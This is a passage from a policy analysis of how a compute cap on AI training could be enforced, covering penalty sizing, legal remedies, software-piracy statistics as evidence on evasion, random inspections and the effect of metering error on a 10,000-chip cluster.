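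For AI computing, the penalty would depend on how often the software checks the entitlement. If a scheduler checked it once, at the start of a 29-day training run, bypassing that check would be one act, with a maximum penalty of $2,500. If each of 10,000 chips had to renew its entitlement daily, bypassing the checks for the same run would be 290,000 acts, with a total penalty between $58 million and $725 million. A compute rule should instead set the penalty per accelerator-hour, so that the run would carry the same penalty under either design.

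### Whether copyright law would cover a compute cap

A plaintiff suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act must show that copyright protects a work, that a technological measure controls access to it, and that the defendant circumvented the measure to gain access. In California and other western states, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant infringed the copyright.

Bypassing a cap in a scheduler would probably not meet this test. The operator owns its training code or has permission to use it, and the cap limits how much computing the code may do, not who may read or run it. If the scheduler is Slurm, its license also lets anyone modify the program.

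A copyright claim would be stronger if the cap were in the chip's firmware, because the chipmaker owns the firmware. But the chipmaker would have to show that the cap protected access to a copyrighted program, even though its real purpose was to limit arithmetic. In 2004 a US appeals court rejected a similar claim by the printer company Lexmark, whose printers checked for approved toner cartridges. The court reasoned that anyone who bought a printer could already read the program inside it, so the check didn't control access to that program. Even if a firmware claim could succeed, it would most naturally belong to the chipmaker, which might not want to sue a large customer.

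### How large a penalty has to be

A rule deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of paying × penalty > gain

To deter hidden use, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain, reasoning that the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968. If a hidden training run would be worth $500 million to an operator who expects a 30 percent chance of being caught and made to pay, the penalty has to exceed $500 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.67 billion.

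| Chance of paying | Penalty needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 30% | $1.67 billion |
| 60% | $833 million |
| 90% | $556 million |

The 30 percent has to cover proof and collection as well as detection. If the limit-setter has a 60 percent chance of noticing the run, then a 70 percent chance of proving it, then a 70 percent chance of collecting the money, the overall chance is only 29 percent. Telemetry improves the chance of noticing. Syntronic's reformatted computers could have lowered the chance of proof, and an operator with no assets in the limit-setter's country would lower the chance of collecting.

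Delay also raises the required penalty. If the operator pays three years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money, the penalty must rise from $1.67 billion to $2.2 billion. The settlement with Ubiquiti took nearly that long, while training runs take weeks.

At a 30 percent chance of paying, Sunlune's $27.5 million would deter a gain of up to about $8 million. That might be enough to protect some software licenses, but it is far too little for a valuable AI model. An operator worth $400 million would have no more reason to fear a $1.67 billion penalty than a $400 million one, since either would bankrupt it. The limit-setter could require a deposit before granting an entitlement, which would at least remove the problem of collecting the penalty.

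The calculation assumes that the operator weighs the possible gain against the risk of being caught, and real executives may not. Some would avoid even a small risk of prison. Others would be so sure nobody would catch them that they would ignore a penalty of any size. A visible inspection program would probably deter that second group more than a higher fine would. Governments competing over AI might also value a model at far more than $500 million, in which case no realistic fine would deter them.

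### Penalties in current AI and export law

Few existing laws limit compute, so there are few penalties for exceeding a limit. The closest penalties are for failing to report or to get a license.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of $1.67 billion would require annual revenue of about $56 billion. A few technology companies are that large, but a new AI company with modest sales and an enormous cluster would face a much smaller fine. The duties apply to the model's provider, not to a data center that only rents out the chips.

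California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As enacted, it allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its safety and reporting rules. If a violator has a 30 percent chance of paying, a $1 million penalty deters gains of up to $300,000.

American export law applies more directly to data-center operators. A company that breaks it can face a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. For an unlicensed transaction of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, the civil penalty could be $600 million. If the operator had a 30 percent chance of paying it, the penalty would deter violations that gain up to $180 million, well short of the $500 million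 gain in the example. Prison terms matter mainly to people a government can arrest, and American agents were able to arrest the seller behind CRACK99 only by persuading him to travel to US territory.

Cadence has faced export penalties as well as piracy. It was the defendant in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2025 *Plea Agreement*, an export-control case. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, according to AllMind AI's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay $140 million to U.S*. Its shares rose 7.8 percent after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard the penalty as a disaster, but the rise doesn't prove they thought it was small, because Cadence released its quarterly results the same day.

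The Bureau of Industry and Security can also deny a company access to American exports. Suppose an operator expects $1.2 billion in profit from chips it hasn't yet received. Losing that profit and paying a $600 million fine would cost it $1.8 billion, which is just enough to deter it from seeking the $500 million gain if the chance of detection is 30 percent. The Bureau would only have to collect the fine, since the operator would lose the $1.2 billion by not receiving the chips. But the threat is weaker if the operator can buy comparable chips from a Chinese manufacturer, or thinks the hidden run will make it successful enough not to need the Bureau's approval.

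### Why damages come too late

Payment can repair much of the harm from software piracy. If Sunlune had bought all the licenses it used, Synopsys would have been paid for them, so an award of money puts it in roughly the position it should have been in. An injunction can then stop further use. But neither remedy removes an AI model that an operator has already trained.

A court could order the operator to delete the model, and there is some precedent for this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so nobody could be sure that the operator had deleted every copy. The operator might also have used the model to generate training data for another one.

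Hidden AI training has to be detected much faster than unauthorized software use usually is. According to Synopsys, Ubiquiti's unauthorized use of its software began in February 2014, and Synopsys discovered it in March 2016. In those 25 months, 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of peak could have completed 26 training runs of 10^25 operations each. Even with daily telemetry, a hidden run would be about 30 percent complete if the limit-setter noticed it on its second day and needed a week to get an order stopping it. The operator could save a checkpoint and finish the work elsewhere, so the order would have to cover the checkpoints as well as the chips.

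The penalty should also give an operator a reason to stop early. An operator that owes $1.67 billion as soon as it exceeds the limit by an hour might as well finish the run. If the same penalty were charged evenly over the run's 7 million accelerator-hours, it would come to about $238 per accelerator-hour, or roughly 80 times the $3 rental price. An operator that stopped after three days, with the model still mostly untrained, would then owe about $170 million. The lower penalty might also lead it to report the violation itself.

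## Estimating how much evasion a compute limit would meet

Whoever sets a compute limit needs a rough idea of how many operators will break it before deciding how many inspectors to hire or how large a penalty to set. There are no data on this for AI compute, because no government yet enforces a running cap. But trade groups, economists and vendors have estimated for decades how much software people use without a license. Their national estimates range from under 3 percent to over 80 percent.

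### How BSA arrived at 37 percent

The best-known figure comes from BSA, a trade group for software vendors. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimated that 37 percent of the software on personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed. The rate was 16 percent in Japan, 62 percent in Russia and 66 percent in China. BSA doesn't appear to have published a newer edition.

Nobody counted unlicensed copies to get these numbers. According to BSA's *Methodology*, the market research firm IDC worked them out by subtraction:

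unlicensed rate = (programs installed − programs legally acquired) ÷ programs installed

IDC estimated the number of programs installed by multiplying the number of PCs that received software that year by the average number of programs per PC. The average came from a survey of more than 20,000 PC users in 32 countries, and IDC used figures from similar countries where it had no survey. It estimated the number of programs legally acquired by dividing the value of each country's software market by an average price.

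A 10 percent error in one input can move the estimated rate of unlicensed software by seven percentage points. Suppose 10 million PCs in a country each received five programs, or 50 million in total. If the software market is worth $1.575 billion and the average price is $50, people acquired 31.5 million programs legally, and the unlicensed rate is 37 percent. If the average price was actually $45, they acquired 35 million legally, and the rate is 30 percent.

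Errors of this kind seem to have occurred. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* (Png, 2010) found that BSA's piracy rates were too high by an average of almost four percentage points from 2003 onward, after BSA changed its consultant and method. Png attributed a slowdown in the yearly decline in piracy, from 2.0 points to 1.1, to the same change. In 2009, IDC defended its estimate for Canada by arguing that the number of programs per PC is stable in low-piracy countries, and that it regularly studied Canada with a confidential method. Geist (2009), a Canadian law professor, took this as an admission that the year's figure was a guess.

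BSA's piracy estimates call for caution because its members benefit when governments take piracy seriously. Still, BSA reported falling rates in most countries, including a drop in China from 77 percent in 2011 to 66 percent in 2017. The bigger problem for compute limits is that BSA's figure leaves out software on servers and mainframes, so it mostly describes office programs, operating systems and games on ordinary PCs.

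### What Windows telemetry showed

Athey and Stern (2015), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, used telemetry from Windows 7 computers that had signed up for automatic updates, on which Microsoft checked the product key about every 90 days. More than 400 million machines sent this data in 2011 and 2012, and they studied an anonymized sample of 10 million. They classed a machine as unlicensed only if it failed every check. A machine could fail, for example, by using a key issued to Dell when another company had built it.

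About 25 percent of the machines were unlicensed. This probably underestimates the rate among the users studied, since people with pirated copies may avoid automatic updates. The two economists excluded customers with volume contracts, which means most large organizations. Both were consulting researchers for Microsoft Research at the time, so the study isn't independent of the vendor, but it comes much closer to a direct count than BSA's method does.

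| Country | BSA: all PC software, 2011 | Athey and Stern: Windows 7, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21% | Under 3% |
| Taiwan | 37% | 30–40% |
| South Korea | 40% | 30–40% |
| Russia | 63% | Nearly 60% |
| China | 77% | Nearly 60% |
| Georgia | 91% | Nearly 80% |

The two methods rank these countries in roughly the same order. Their results differ most, proportionally, for Japan, where BSA's rate is at least seven times higher. Part of the gap may be real, because people may pirate other programs more often than Windows. But subtraction is also least reliable where piracy is rare, because the installed and legal totals are almost equal and a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. A limit-setter that estimated hidden AI computing by subtracting reported use from estimated use would have the same problem with its most compliant operators.

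Richer countries had less piracy, but Athey and Stern found no significant effect of income after accounting for legal institutions, broadband and a few other factors. Moscow and Sydney had similar incomes per person, yet 56 percent of the machines in Moscow were unlicensed, compared with 15 percent in Sydney. The evidence is a correlation across 95 countries and concerns people and small firms more than data centers, but it suggests that an operator's wealth is a poor guide to whether it will comply, and that the courts it answers to are a better one.

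### Newer figures and vendor surveys

More recent official figures count website visits. EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024), a study by the EU's intellectual property office, added data on software piracy for 2021 to 2023. Bornas (2026), in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, gave the 2023 figure as 0.9 visits per internet user per month. Nobody can convert visit counts into a share of unlicensed software, because a visit doesn't always lead to an installation and one download can supply a whole company.

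Revenera (2025) surveyed 501 software producers and asked separately about three kinds of unlicensed use. Piracy, which means removing or bypassing the license check, was named as a major cause of lost revenue by 31 percent. Twenty-five percent said the same of deliberate misuse, such as cloning a machine to multiply its licenses, and 23 percent of overuse, which can be accidental. Revenera sells tools for finding unlicensed users, so it has an interest in large numbers. It also reports that only 31 percent of the producers used telemetry to look for unlicensed use, so their answers were partly guesses.

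BetaNews' *Most organizations are accidental software pirates* (2014) described a Flexera and IDC report that found 85 percent of organizations were breaking the terms of at least some licenses, often without meaning to. This doesn't contradict BSA's 37 percent, which is a share of programs rather than organizations. A company with 1,000 licensed programs and one unlicensed copy counts toward the 85 percent. Compute statistics would have the same ambiguity, because a large share of operators might exceed a limit while only a tiny share of computing was above it, or the reverse.

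### Why lawsuits can't supply a rate

Court records describe evasion in far more detail than any survey, but they cover only companies that a vendor detected, could reach and thought worth suing. A vendor that catches 20 companies could be detecting 80 percent of 25 offenders or 5 percent of 400. The cases against Ubiquiti and Sunlune don't help to estimate the detection rate.

Enforcement records also depend on how hard the enforcers look. Among the 25 largest US ports in 2005, the top three seized over 100 times more counterfeit goods, per dollar of relevant imports, than the bottom five. Differences in the cargo may explain some of this, but probably not a factor of 100.

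Whoever sets the limit could estimate evasion by inspecting operators at random. Suppose there are 40 large clusters and inspectors thoroughly examine 20 of them, chosen by lottery. If four of the 40 were cheating, the inspectors would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing all four, so if they found no cheating, there would probably be at most a few cheaters. Software vendors can't sample this way because they have no list of users to draw from.

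### Three kinds of operator

Some operators would exceed a limit by mistake, because large organizations often don't know what they are running. In Flexera's *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), fewer than a third of organizations reported having an accurate view of the AI software they used. A license server prevents this kind of mistake by blocking the 51st engineer on a 50-seat license, and IBM's milder charge for a misconfigured metering tool gives an honest customer time to fix it. A scheduler for AI chips would prevent accidental overuse by blocking any job above the cap.

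A company that cheats for money is harder to stop. Strong signatures have made entitlements difficult to forge, but companies have instead used altered programs or changed their machines' identities. Combining telemetry and audits with a contract that makes missing records expensive has worked better. Ansari expects commercial evaders to avoid physical attacks and attack a control's logic, for instance by replacing firmware on chips that check it poorly or by disguising one kind of work as another. Signed firmware can block the replacement, but disguised work calls for auditors who understand the workload.

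Almost nothing in the record has worked against a state-backed operator. Vendors usually respond to violations by suing or withdrawing support, but a government can shield an operator from lawsuits and pay engineers to replace the lost support. No license server was designed to resist the state laboratories Ansari describes, which can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

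Ansari argues for making tampering evident instead of impossible. This argument still holds against states, because their laboratories would have to repeat the attack on each chip. If ten laboratories could each unlock one chip a day, they would need 1,000 days to unlock 10,000 chips. The protection would be sufficient if each attack left a mark that an inspector could find later.

Such marks become more useful as the evasion grows. Suppose a state has declared 10,000 H200s and inspectors examine 100 at random. If the state had altered 1,000 of them, enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, the inspectors would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing every altered chip. If it had altered only 100, they would miss them all 36 percent of the time, but those chips could perform only about a tenth as many operations.

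This reasoning has two gaps. Inspectors can't sample chips that the state never declared. A state could also compromise the design or the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat. Every chip from the production run would then have the same hidden flaw, and no individual chip would look altered.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A software vendor cares about its total revenue. In Revenera's previous survey, 9 percent of producers said they lost more than 30 percent of their revenue to piracy, and these companies were still in business. But a compute limit can fail because of a single operator. If 100 operators each have a 1 percent chance of carrying out a hidden training run this year, the expected compliance rate is 99 percent, which a vendor would be happy with, but the chance of at least one hidden run is 63 percent.

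A customer with a pirated crash simulator also gets no technical support from the vendor and may not get the next version. But a regulator would have to persuade the chipmaker to withhold updates on its behalf.

Vendors often don't use this power, though. When someone leaked a Windows 7 key that Microsoft had issued to Lenovo, Microsoft kept sending updates to the people who used it, saying it wanted to protect people from malware. It only turned their desktop background black and showed a warning every 30 minutes, and websites soon explained how to remove both. A vendor might also tolerate piracy because, as Athey and Stern describe, it can widen a program's user base while customers who care less about the price keep paying. Piracy rates therefore partly reflect what vendors chose to allow, and a regulator that tried harder might see lower rates.

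The strongest reason for optimism is that chips are much harder to copy than software. Athey and Stern traced more than 90 percent of the Windows piracy they observed to just 12 product keys, each of which worked on any number of machines and cost nothing to share. An evader would have to physically obtain every H200 chip. At $30,000 each, 10,000 of them cost $300 million, and they need about 13 megawatts of power when busy.

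The supply of relevant chips is also small. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, and that a handful of developers work at the frontier. A regulator could know each of those developers individually. Software vendors could never identify every potential pirate, even among their largest customers' staff, because any engineer with a laptop could become one.

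This advantage could shrink. People can share an altered scheduler or a firmware flaw as easily as a Windows key, even though they can't copy the chips. Training may also become less concentrated. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. If it can, a limit that relies on finding large buildings would be harder to enforce.

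### Whether the operators that matter would comply

Most operators would probably obey a compute limit, if only because most would never come near it. A hospital or an online shop has no use for 10^26 operations. Larger companies have customers, lenders and export permits to lose, and employees who might report a violation. In Revenera's survey, 43 percent of software producers had learned about unlicensed use from whistleblowers, and a hidden run on 10,000 chips would involve engineers, technicians and accountants. Windows piracy was rare in Japan and fairly uncommon in the United States and Britain, even though pirating a copy was easy and almost nobody faced punishment.

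An overall compliance rate can be misleading because the limit matters only for operators that want to exceed it. Suppose ten of 200 operators are training leading models. If six operators cheat, the compliance rate is 97 percent. But all six could be among the ten, and then most of the operators the limit was meant to restrain would be ignoring it.

Those ten also have the most to gain and the best engineers. O'Gara and colleagues describe how suspicion could increase evasion, since a developer that thinks its rivals are cheating may cheat too, to avoid falling behind. Strict controls can also push governments toward evasion. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which excessive strictness speeds up a rival country's own chip industry, and the limit-setter's register would not include those chips.

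Both arguments seem right about the operators they describe. High compliance among the 190 is very weak evidence of compliance among the ten, so the body that sets the limit should report the two groups separately and send most of its inspectors to the ten. It should also publish enough of the inspectors' findings for each developer to see that its rivals are being watched.

### A yearly cap on 10,000 chips

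The design in this table is for one declared cluster of 10,000 H200s, which could supply 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year. The cap is 70 million accelerator-hours, or about 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One H200 allocated for one hour, whatever the purpose |
| Entitlement | A signed record that lists the 10,000 chips' keys, releases 17.5 million hours and expires after a quarter |
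| Run-time count | Jobs last at most 24 hours and start only if the remaining allowance covers them; the limit-setter receives the running total every ten minutes and keeps a copy |
| Outage rule | Up to 24 hours a quarter out of contact, with every chip counted as busy; after that, jobs save their work and pause |
| Report | Job records every month; a missing report counts as twice the cluster's full capacity |
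| Cross-check | Daily electricity readings from the utility, the chipmaker's delivery records, and 12 surprise visits a year, each testing 100 random chips |
| Penalty | $238 per hidden hour, and no new entitlement until the operator has paid |

Under the outage rule, an operator gains nothing by unplugging the cable, because 24 hours without contact uses up 240,000 hours of allowance whether or not the chips were working. An honest operator with a bad network connection would lose at most 1.4 percent of its quarterly allowance this way before its jobs had to pause.

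The penalty rate is set to deter a $500 million run when the chance of having to pay is 30 percent. At that rate, the penalty for 3.7 million hidden hours is about $880 million, nearly three times what the chips cost, and may be too large to collect. The entitlement should therefore also let the limit-setter take the chips.

### What a 5 percent metering error would allow

Suppose the operator uses its whole allowance, but the count runs 5 percent low. When the meter shows 70 million hours, true use is 70 ÷ 0.95 = 73.7 million, so about 3.7 million hours are hidden. At 40 percent of peak speed:

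3.68 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about half the EU's threshold of 10^25. These chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same hidden hours of 8-bit work would slightly exceed it.

| Count runs low by | Hidden hours in a year | Share of 10^25 operations, 16-bit | Share of 10^25 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 million | 10% | 20% |
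| 2% | 1.4 million | 20% | 41% |
| 5% | 3.7 million | 52% | 105% |
| 10% | 7.8 million | 111% | 222% |

Only a consistent error has this effect. If each chip's daily reading were off by 5 percent at random, too high as often as too low, the errors would almost cancel over 3.65 million readings, and the yearly total would typically be wrong by less than 2,000 hours. An operator that wants to cheat needs a meter that always errs in its favor, so the limit-setter should test meters for bias and worry much less about random error.

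The operator could hide the 3.7 million hours by leaving about 420 busy chips out of the count all year. This would raise its electricity use by 3.4 percent, which warm weather might explain. But an inspector could test 100 random chips and compare what each was doing with the operator's count at that moment. This check would miss all of the uncounted chips only about once in 75 visits.

Alternatively, it could run the entire cluster for 15 days without reporting it. Monthly visits at random times would have only about a 40 percent chance of catching this. Electricity readings would reveal it easily, because a supposedly idle site would be drawing 13 megawatts instead of 4. The two checks cover each other's weaknesses if the utility supplies daily figures, but a yearly bill would average the 15 days into the same 3.4 percent.

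If the permitted error is a fixed percentage, it can hide more computation as clusters grow. With 200,000 chips and a cap 20 times larger, a 5 percent error would hide about 10^26 16-bit operations. Keeping hidden use below 10^25 8-bit operations would require a count accurate to within 0.25 percent, which no electricity reading could confirm. The limit-setter should instead define the permitted error in accelerator-hours, so that the largest operators have to meet the strictest percentage standard.

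Even a perfect meter would miss chips that the operator never declared. About 800 H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision in a year. They would cost $24 million and draw roughly one megawatt, less than many ordinary factories use. A limit-setter with a fixed budget would probably gain more from tracing missing chips through delivery records than from reducing the metering error from 5 percent to 1 percent.
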